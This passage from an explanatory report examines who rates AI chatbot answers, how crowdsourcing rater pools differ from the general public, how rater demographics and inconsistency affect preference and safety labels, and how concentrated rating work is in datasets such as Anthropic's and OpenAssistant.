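It is less certain that the preference exists. Juzek and Ward's main test found it statistically significant, but that test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes no preference at all. (The very strong significance that they report for this model comes from comparing 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%.)

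Even if the preference is real, the experiment provides little evidence about African English. Juzek and Ward had excluded every abstract containing any of the 21 words from their earlier paper, because people had begun to react against those words, so nobody rated the word "delve". The experiment also had no comparison group from the United States or Britain, which might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task is responsible. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Hurried raters anywhere might also take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

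Evidence from other languages is also inconclusive. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that, in this comparison, GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. A quirk of Nigerian English would not obviously spread to so many languages, but it might if models learn their preferences mostly from English data and then translate them.

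African raters may have taught ChatGPT the word "delve", but this is unproven, and nobody has publicly identified the raters who supposedly did so. Only one African, a Zimbabwean, appears in the InstructGPT survey, which more than half the pool did not answer. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI for Llama, but has no record of Nigerians rating Llama 2's answers. Kenyan and Pakistani workers lost access to Remotasks at the same time as Nigerians, so even a clear change between the two models would not point to Nigeria in particular.

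### From location to values

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) describes a bias towards American English across the whole training process. If raters regularly passed on their own way of speaking, models trained by a global workforce should sound less American than this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) finds that post-training makes most models worse at matching a user's spelling and level of formality. The researchers then added preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect. Up to 20,000 of these pairs (14% of the preference data) had no effect on new prompts. With 60,000 pairs (33%), matching improved in all four training runs, but unevenly. The experiment did not vary who the raters were, but it suggests that a small amount of dialect-matching data has little effect on a model's style.

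Models' opinions show a similar gap. Much of the data workforce lives in Africa, Asia and Latin America, yet researchers have found that tuning moves models towards US opinion. One possible reason is that those models' raters were mostly American, like Anthropic's red-teamers, while workers elsewhere labelled images and moderated posts. Another is that raters abroad apply their client's guidelines rather than their own views. Pidoux and colleagues describe moderators in Africa working from rules that were written for English-speaking Western markets and fit the moderators' own societies badly. A Kenyan rater who closely follows an American company's instructions may give much the same ratings as an American, so knowing where raters live is not enough to predict a model's values.

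## How do crowdsourcing platform workers differ from the general public?

Raters can be very different from other people in their country because they have chosen to do paid tasks online. Anthropic found many of its early raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and academic researchers often use Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Both platforms are opt-in, meaning people sign themselves up. In a random-sample survey, researchers pick people first and then ask them to take part.

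Survey researchers have compared platform workers with the public for more than a decade, mostly in the United States. They studied people who answer questionnaires rather than people who rate chatbots, but developers have recruited from the same websites. The main gap in the evidence is Upwork. The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys described earlier mixed Upwork freelancers with workers from other sources, so they give no separate figures for it. MTurk is much better documented, but it closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so its figures now help explain existing datasets rather than future ones.

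### Age, education, income, politics and religion

Early studies were fairly positive about MTurk, partly because the usual alternative was a student sample. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (2012) found its American workers more diverse and representative than the student and convenience samples that political scientists typically used in experiments. Huff and Tingley (2015), in *Who are These People?*, compared MTurk workers with a large national election survey, looking at age, gender and race in combination. This is a stricter test than checking each trait separately, because a pool can have the right share of women and the right share of older people but hardly any older women.

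Later comparisons are less favorable. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, asked 800 people from MTurk and two groups of 800 from Prolific 30 questions about online privacy and security. They balanced one Prolific group only by gender and recruited the other through Prolific's paid "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. They compared the answers with those from a 2019 random-sample survey of 4,272 Americans.

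| | US benchmark | Prolific, representative option | Prolific, gender-balanced | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 20% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
| Aged 30–49 | 33% | 34% | 43% | 66% |
| Aged 50–64 | 26% | 30% | 9% | 10% |
| Aged 65 or over | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| High school or less | 38% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| College degree | 30% | 53% | 52% | 66% |
| Men | 48% | 49% | 50% | 68% |
| Black | 12% | 13% | 4% | 13% |

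The quotas made the Prolific sample similar to the country's population on the traits they covered, although it still had too few people over 65. They did not improve the match on education. People who never went to college make up 13% of both Prolific groups, compared with 38% of the benchmark.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, add income, politics and religion to the comparison. In late 2024 they surveyed 1,510 American adults through Prolific's representative option and 1,099 through Ipsos and other commercial panels, whose quotas also covered region, education and income.

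| | Census | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 32% | 39% | 51% |
| Income under $50,000 | 32% | 25% | 58% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Average ideology (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | No figure | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | No figure | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | No figure | 29% | 64% |

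(The published census figures for education add up to only 78%, apparently because the total includes children. Leaving children out gives the 32% in the table.)

The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and less religious. It also seems to have been much poorer, but the income gap is suspiciously large for a group in which half had degrees. Some people may have reported their own earnings rather than their household's. The gap in experience with AI is easier to believe, because Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts national use at about a third of adults in 2024, much closer to the Ipsos figure than to Prolific's. National use had risen to about half by February 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

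The widest comparison of platforms is *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, which gave one survey to 13,053 people between June 2022 and November 2023 and compared the results with the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Samples from Lucid and Forthright, two suppliers that fill demographic quotas, matched this benchmark most closely on demographics and attitudes. Samples from Prolific and the similar platform CloudResearch Connect matched it less closely, but their members answered more attentively. Every sample matched the benchmark less closely for Republicans, especially on gun control.

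The label "representative" is therefore too strong for what Prolific's option provides. In a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Langer (2026) quoted the association's advice against claiming that opt-in samples are representative.

### Four steps into the pool

To end up in a rater pool, a person must join the platform, qualify for the task, see it before it fills up, and stay long enough to supply ratings. Each step can change the mix of people whose ratings are collected.

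Joining a crowdsourcing platform takes internet access, spare time and an interest in small payments. Tang and colleagues' benchmark survey lends tablets to people who are offline, whereas a platform reaches only those already online. Who joins also varies by platform. Prolific had more than twice as many women as men in the United States in 2022, while two-thirds of the MTurk sample were men.

Whoever posts the task then decides who qualifies. Tang and colleagues admitted only MTurk workers who had completed more than 50 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%, a common filter against careless work that also shuts out newcomers. Workers can easily lie to get past filters based on personal traits. Wessling, Huber and Netzer, in *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, found that as many as 80% of the people completing a study had misstated who they were or what they owned to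 get in. A developer that advertises for conservative raters may therefore get some liberals who want the work. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that checking identities against voter records made a poll less accurate, because it removed genuine respondents. Workers who qualify may still leave the judging to AI. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of MTurk workers used AI to complete their tasks.

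An open task goes to whoever takes it first, so the speed at which a sample fills affects who is in it. The MTurk sample took 2 hours to fill, the gender-balanced Prolific sample 2.5 hours, and the representative Prolific sample 49 hours. The representative sample also cost $2,784 instead of $1,600. Nearly half of the gender-balanced Prolific sample were under 30, compared with under a quarter of the representative one. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that MTurk's busiest workers took many tasks before others could, so researchers were in effect sampling from only about 7,000 people. *Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) also warned that MTurk's population was small and possibly overused.

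In the nine-sample comparison, frequent study-takers gave better-quality answers but were concentrated in the less representative samples. A developer that keeps inviting back its most careful raters may therefore make its pool less representative of the public. This could have happened at Anthropic, which relied heavily on a small group of regular MTurk workers.

### How much error does selection cause?

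An unusual pool gives the wrong average only if people's chance of taking part is related to their answers. For a large pool, the size of the error is:

pool's mean − population's mean = Cov(c, v) / c̄

Here c is a person's chance of taking part, c̄ is the average chance across the population, and v is the person's response, such as 1 for preferring answer A and 0 for B. Cov(c, v) is the covariance of c and v, which is the average of c × v minus the product of their averages. It is positive if people who are more likely to take part tend to have higher values of v, and zero if v tends neither to rise nor fall with c.

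The formula holds because someone with twice the chance of taking part counts twice as much in the expected result. The pool's mean is therefore the average of c × v divided by c̄. Subtracting the population's mean leaves the covariance of c and v divided by c̄.

Suppose 40% of a country's people are comfortable with technology, and 70% of them prefer answer A. Among the other 60%, only 40% prefer A. The country as a whole prefers A by 52% to 48%. Now suppose that people who are comfortable with technology have a 3 in 1,000 chance of joining the rater pool and everyone else has a 1 in 1,000 chance:

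- The average chance is 0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0018.
- The average of c × v is 0.4 × 0.003 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00108.
- The covariance is 0.00108 − 0.0018 × 0.52 = 0.000144.
- The error is 0.000144 / 0.0018 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

The pool therefore prefers A 60% of the time. Training would magnify the difference. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, a model trained on the whole country's preferences would give A about 69% of the time, while one trained on the pool's preferences would give it about 98%.

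Recruiting twice as many people in the same way would leave the error at eight points, because it would double both the covariance and the average chance.

The error also varies by question, because the covariance does. Tang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change for a platform's results to match the benchmark. For Prolific's representative sample, this averaged 5% on perceptions, such as trust in companies' privacy policies, 7% on beliefs about what rights people should have, 22% on behaviour, mainly social media use, and 23% on factual knowledge. People who do online studies for money probably know more about the internet than most, so large errors on behaviour and knowledge make sense. Hargittai and Shaw (2020), in *Comparing Internet Experiences and Prosociality*, also compared MTurk with a national sample, and Shaw has since warned that online samples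 are especially risky for studying online behaviour. Some of the gap Tang and colleagues found may reflect the passage of time, since their benchmark dates from June 2019 and their own surveys from February 2022.

### Does the skew disappear after controlling for measured traits?

Researchers agree that platform workers differ from the general public, but not on whether a questionnaire can capture all the differences. Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016) compared MTurk workers with respondents to the American National Election Studies and found that much of the difference disappeared after controlling for measured traits. If that holds generally, a 30-year-old liberal graduate on MTurk answers much like other 30-year-old liberal graduates, and a developer that records the right traits can correct the imbalance by weighting responses.

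However, joining a platform may depend on something nobody recorded. For example, a third of people in the same country might be graduates, with 60% of graduates comfortable with technology, compared with 30% of non-graduates. Graduates then make up 41% of the pool. A developer that knows its raters' education, but not how comfortable they are with technology, can weight graduates back down to 33%. This only lowers the pool's preference for A from 60% to 59.4%, when the true figure is 52%. Almost all of the error remains because people comfortable with technology are over-represented among both the graduates and the non-graduates in the pool. If joining had depended only on education, the same correction would have removed the error.

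Several newer results are closer to this example than to Levay and colleagues' finding. Tang and colleagues kept only MTurk workers who were under 50 or had some college education, then weighted them by age, sex, education and race. This reduced the average distance from the benchmark only from 29% to 28%. The distance fell to 17% when they also dropped the 39% of workers whose answers to an open question were nonsensical, irrelevant or copied. The full set of corrections reduced the distance for Prolific's representative sample from 13% to 11%.

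Those corrections left out politics and religion, but adding them may not make opt-in panels as accurate as randomly recruited ones. In 2021, Pew Research Center compared three opt-in panels with three panels recruited at random from postal addresses. It weighted all six on 12 variables, including party, religion and how often people used the internet. The opt-in panels still had larger errors on average across 27 benchmark questions. In an earlier comparison of online samples, Pew had found that a sample's match to the country on gender, age, race and education was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

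The most direct evidence on views of AI comes from Pauketat and colleagues, whose Prolific and Ipsos groups differed significantly on 82% of questions. A ban on developing sentient AI had 57% support in the Prolific group and 66% in the Ipsos group. The Prolific group also showed less moral concern for AI, and the traits in the researchers' model, including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, explained only 4.3% of that gap. On four of the six attitude scales, the measured traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction, so controlling for them would have widened the gap between the groups.

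This also makes it less likely that comfort with technology is the missing trait. Pauketat and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI, a similar trait, tended to show more moral concern for AI. Prolific's members had more exposure but less concern, so something else must have outweighed their exposure.

The Ipsos group is an imperfect baseline, though, because it also came from opt-in panels. Quota-filled samples of that kind tended to contain more careless answers in the nine-sample comparison, so part of the gap may come from inattentive people in the Ipsos group rather than from anything unusual about Prolific's members.

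Both sides may be right, but about different questions. Party and ideology predict many political opinions well, so adjusting for them should remove much of the skew in a political survey. No standard survey question predicts people's feelings about AI nearly as well. A developer should therefore probably trust this kind of adjustment more for answers about taxes than for answers about how a chatbot should behave.

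Correcting a sample's average may not correct the differences between groups within it. The nine-sample comparison repeated a well-known experiment in which people support more spending on "the poor" than on "welfare". The overall effect appeared in every sample, but differences by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative ones, and weighting did not recover them in the others. Thompson and Pickett (2019) explain how selection can distort relationships like these. If people join a platform either because they need money or because they enjoy technology, members who don't need the money will mostly be technology enthusiasts. Wealth and enthusiasm will then appear related among members even if they are unrelated in the country as a whole. Conservatives or older people on a platform may differ from those elsewhere in similar ways. However, Tang and colleagues found that age,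 race and education groups in Prolific's representative sample were moderately representative of the same groups nationally.

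## Do people from different groups rate chatbot answers differently?

An unbalanced rater pool distorts a dataset more when the over-represented groups rate differently from everyone else. Unlike the early company surveys, several newer datasets link raters' traits to their ratings. They show some average differences between groups, but these vary a lot with the subject and are a poor guide to how any one person will rate.

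### Which models do people prefer?

For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. In late 2023 these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the participant the number. The participant then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model.

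The project's first case study examined whether different people raise different topics. The researchers sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted people's choice of topic. About 11% of the tested differences were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But in 84% of the clusters of very similar messages, the writers were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would produce. One cluster, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious people.

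When groups ask about different topics, their ratings can differ in ways that look like differences in taste. If older people ask about elections more often, they will give lower average ratings to a model that answers election questions badly, even if younger people would judge the same answers just as harshly.

The second case study ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places below its overall position. Meta's Llama 2 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Results also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but worse in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

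Some of this movement is probably chance. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 participants, the rankings varied so much that many of the top ten models were about equally likely to come first. The UK and US samples had quotas of at least 300 people each, which left an average of fewer than 200 for each of the other regions. With 21 models and seven regions, a few large moves were likely by chance, so Mistral's rise is weak evidence of a distinctively African preference.

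The third case study is the most relevant to rater pools. The researchers simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. The group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers then measured how much other people liked that choice. They repeated this with many random groups, separately for the UK and the US:

- Small groups made worse choices. A random group of 10 was more likely than a random group of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less.
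- Groups of 100 American men tended to pick models that the US sample as a whole liked less than those picked by mixed groups of 100.
- Groups of 100 White Americans picked models that the US sample as a whole liked more than those picked by mixed groups, but that non-White participants liked less.

The all-White group may have produced higher average satisfaction than a representative group because most of the sample was White, so 100 White raters gave a less noisy measure of the majority's taste than a mixed group of the same size. A developer that checked only average satisfaction would prefer the all-White group and not notice that everyone else was less satisfied.

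No model was most people's first choice. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. Picking at random from four models would give 25%.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a much larger study, HUMAINE, covering 28 models and 23,404 people in the US and UK. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits samples of this kind and so benefits if developers believe that demographics matter. They have published the data, so others can check the results.

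Each HUMAINE participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. Petrova and colleagues added the rater's groups to the Bradley–Terry formula:

advantage of A over B = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

Here θ is a model's general skill, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. Estimating the adjustments together helps separate, for example, the effect of being young from that of being a Democrat. The method also pulls each group's adjustments towards zero unless the data clearly support them, which limits the influence of chance results.

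On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Older participants also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

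Ranks can make differences look larger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the difference between age groups may reflect what they chose to talk about. The results therefore don't show whether a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old would disagree about the same answer.

The small political effect should also be interpreted cautiously, because the most common subjects were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Democrats and Republicans might well disagree more about answers on immigration than about answers on cooking, where they have little reason to disagree. Ordinary conversations also gave participants little basis for judging safety, and 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" ended in a tie, compared with 10% of comparisons on the overall winner.

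### What counts as unsafe?

To compare how groups judge safety, researchers need conversations whose safety is debatable and raters who all see the same ones. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people deliberately provoked an early Google chatbot into saying something undesirable. It has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from 173 raters in the US and India, while most labelling projects collect three to five per item. For another 350 conversations, 123 US raters each rated the full set, so differences in topic can't explain differences between groups there.

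For the set of 350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104, of whom 49 belonged to the youngest generation, Gen Z. Raters answered 16 questions about possible problems, such as hatred, misinformation and political bias. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Of all ratings, 33% were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

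Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so of these two groups, only the Black raters would have labelled it unsafe by majority vote.

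The researchers chose this example as an illustration, and chance would produce a few gaps this large among 350 conversations. But chance is a less convincing explanation when the conversation is about racist violence against Black Americans. Homan and colleagues also cite earlier research on social media posts, which found that raters' traits were more closely related to their ratings of anti-Black posts than to their ratings of merely vulgar ones. Group differences may be concentrated in the small share of material that concerns a particular group.

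Homan and colleagues then looked for patterns across all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, using a multilevel model. In simplified form:

rating = overall average + rater's adjustment + conversation's adjustment + effects of the rater's traits

The rater's adjustment captures how strict that person is in general, and the conversation's adjustment captures how alarming most people find that conversation. Without these adjustments, several hundred ratings from one strict person would each count as independent evidence that everyone in that person's group is strict.

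Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a possible problem. East Asian women were less likely to do so, and by the model's estimate they were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Researchers call such effects intersectional, meaning that you can't calculate them by adding the average effect of being a woman to the average effect of being East Asian. Balancing a rater pool by race and gender separately may therefore not be enough.

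These particular results are uncertain. The data include only 24 East Asian raters of any gender. The model had no term for country, although DICES recruited in both India and the US, so the South Asian results may partly reflect where the raters live. The age results are also unclear. The paper's text reports 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each older generation, but the caption to its graph of age effects has "unsafe" ratings falling with age.

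Ratings also differed by expertise. Google's in-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". These experts also write rater guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd used its own sense of what is harmful. Balancing the crowd's demographics would not necessarily remove this difference.

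### How well do group traits predict a person's ratings?

In Homan and colleagues' analysis, the rater and the conversation together explained about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. The increase would be small even if demographics mattered a lot, because the model's adjustment for each rater already captures everything stable about how they rate, including anything they share with their group.

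A better test is to predict the ratings of people the model has never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the US. The ratings came from the 350-conversation DICES set and four other datasets, which covered the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the sentiment and intimacy of tweets. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the rater, or both.

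When the model already had other ratings by the same people, demographic traits improved its predictions slightly, and the raters' ID numbers improved them far more. Adding traits to the ID numbers did not improve the predictions further. For new raters, traits barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

Even the slight improvement for familiar raters had little to do with groups. It came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset, such as the only Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree, so their traits identified them as individuals. For raters who shared a profile with others, the traits brought no consistent gain. This is also a reason to doubt that a developer can replace missing raters by asking a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman.

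In the DICES test, the model learned from only 86 raters before predicting new ones, which is too few to learn much about any group. The small sample can't fully explain the result, because the sentiment dataset had 1,036 raters for training and gave a similar one. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test politics or religion, which some of the datasets did not record. They also note that an earlier study found the opposite, that traits improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

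Knowing who the rater is may also help less with preference data, where raters choose between answers instead of scoring them. An ID number lets a model learn that someone is generally harsh, which helps it predict that person's scores. But if a rater is equally harsh on two answers, the harshness doesn't change which one they choose.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between groups. Its 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK, judged 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma by choosing the better of two actions, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. American and English raters both chose it 42% of the time. The widest gap between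 any two sizeable groups was six percentage points, between people aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%).

However, these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they can hide disagreement. Two groups that each favour the empathetic action in 42% of dilemmas could disagree about 84% of them if they never favoured it in the same ones. Such extreme disagreement is unlikely, but similar averages don't rule out a smaller amount. The comparison also leaves out race, politics and religion, and the raters judged what a person should do rather than how well a chatbot had answered.

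### How a weak predictor can still change a label

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size prefer answer A to answer B. Someone who guesses a person's choice from their group will be right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in individual choices (0.05² divided by 0.25). A test like Orlikowski and colleagues' would show almost no effect of group membership.

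A rater pool combines many people's choices, though. Personal quirks point in different directions and tend to cancel out, but a lean that a whole group shares does not. The table shows how often most of the raters would prefer A if a developer recruited them all from one group:

| Raters | All from the first group | All from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
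| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With three raters, the group they come from hardly matters. With a thousand, it almost completely decides the majority label.

Training has a similar effect. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, the trained model would give A about 88% of the time if it learned from the first group's preferences and about 12% of the time if it learned from the second group's. A trait that explains 1% of the variation between people can therefore reverse a model's usual answer. In their US–German study, Ali and colleagues test whether anything similar happens when real models learn from different groups.

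This result depends on raters being closely divided on the question. If 85% of the first group and 75% of the second preferred A, the gap would still be ten points, but a model trained on either pool would give A more than 99.9% of the time. A developer that can balance its pool for only some questions should choose those on which people are most evenly divided.

### Do raters have settled preferences?

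All of this assumes that a rating expresses a preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not. They draw on 60 years of survey research, beginning with the finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Researchers call a response with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question. People may also understand the question differently, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

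Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often people rate inconsistently by finding pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, 36% of 673 pairs differed by that much. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

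The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be opinions formed on the spot, four to be errors such as careless reading, and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases.

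PRISM's design may explain some of the inconsistency. Participants scored each opening answer next to up to three others, so the same plain greeting could score higher beside a refusal than beside a friendlier reply. The scale also showed no numbers to help participants repeat an earlier score. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale can add noise to a person's ratings. Asking raters to choose the better answer would avoid some of these problems, though raters with no opinion would still have to choose.

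Inconsistency matters more when it pushes ratings in one direction, as it did in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent raters, the majority harm label changed for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that treating all raters equally gives unstable judgments too much weight and makes the labels too permissive.

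However, a consistency filter may select strict raters rather than careful ones, because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Having fewer raters would by itself also flip some close majorities. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of filter can change a dataset's standard of harm, but it does not show which version of the labels is better.

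Dropping inconsistent raters does not necessarily exclude any particular group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, ideology and psychological measures explained little or none of the inconsistency. But developers should check this for each dataset, because other quality filters may remove more people from some groups than from others. Filtering out careless raters from the 350-conversation DICES set removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women.

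Random answers would normally make groups look more alike. Suppose that 30% of each group have no view and pick at random, and that among the rest, 70% of one group and 50% of the other prefer answer A. The measured preferences would be 64% and 50%, so a 20-point gap among people with views would look like 14 points. Random answers may therefore be one reason why demographic traits seem to predict so little.

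It is a harder problem when groups interpret a question differently, because this can create a stable difference between them that looks like a difference in values. Asking people the same question twice would not expose the problem, since each person would interpret it the same way both times. If older raters took "safe" to mean accurate and younger ones took it to mean inoffensive, balancing the pool by age would average the answers to two different questions. Clearer guidelines would be a better remedy.

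Raters do have some stable tendencies, however. In Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, giving a model each rater's identity improved its predictions about texts it had not seen. Those tendencies could include habits, such as using the low end of a scale, as well as real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings carry real information, especially where one answer is clearly better. They suggest that developers repeat a small number of items to measure how stable their raters' judgments are. It is still unclear whether dropping inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better model.

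## How much can a few raters influence a model?

Raters' stable habits and preferences affect a model more when a few people supply most of the data. A rater who makes 2,000 comparisons has about a hundred times the influence of one who makes 20. In several well-known datasets, a small share of the raters produced most of the data.

### How concentrated is the work?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that early in the project, roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Anthropic reviewed these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and chose its regular "select" workers from among them. A worker who did only a few tasks therefore had little chance of selection, however good their judgment.

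In Anthropic's red-teaming data, roughly 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while everyone else averaged 28. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that accounting for the busiest workers did not change its main results. But those results measure how easily people could make each model misbehave, not whose idea of harm the reward model learned.

OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited its sources, relied on even fewer people. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of its 56 contractors provided about half the data.

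More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, but Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset. They chart the distribution without stating a percentage, and warn that the dataset probably over-represents these users' values and interests. The project awarded points for completed tasks and ranked volunteers on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards, which may have encouraged the imbalance.

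Conversations are much less concentrated among a few raters in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its 3,603 raters held a median of 26 conversations, and the busiest held 249. At least half of the raters held 26 or more, so the dataset has at least 46,800 conversations, and no rater supplied more than about 0.5% of them.

### The effective number of raters

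A small pool can miss a minority view by chance. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random pool of 40 people has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including nobody who holds it. If only 2% holds it, the chance is about 45%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person who holds the view, a developer would need 59 raters for the 5% view and 149 for the 2% view.

A rater who does little of the work has little influence, even if their view is rare in the pool. If 20 people in a pool of 200 supply 80% of the data, the pool will almost certainly include someone with a view held by 5% of the population, but there is a 36% chance that none of the busiest 20 hold it. There is also about a 1 in 13 chance that three or more of them do, in which case the view gets at least 12% of the data, more than twice its share of the population.

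Statisticians summarize this kind of imbalance with an effective number:

effective number of raters = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first rater's share of the data, s₂ the second rater's share, and so on. If everyone supplies the same amount, the effective number equals the actual number. In the pool of 200, if the work is split equally within each group, the busy 20 supply 4% each and the other 180 about 0.11% each. The squared shares add up to 0.0322, so the effective number is about 31. Differences between people therefore cause about as much chance error in this pool's average as in the average of 31 raters who supply equal amounts.

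The same formula gives limits for the real datasets. The first three figures are upper limits because they are calculated as if raters did equal amounts of work within the busy group and within the rest. Any inequality within either group would lower them.

| Dataset | Concentration | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early helpful and harmless data | About 20 people supplied 80% | At most about 31 |
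| Anthropic, red-teaming | About 50 of 324 people supplied 80% | At most about 77 |
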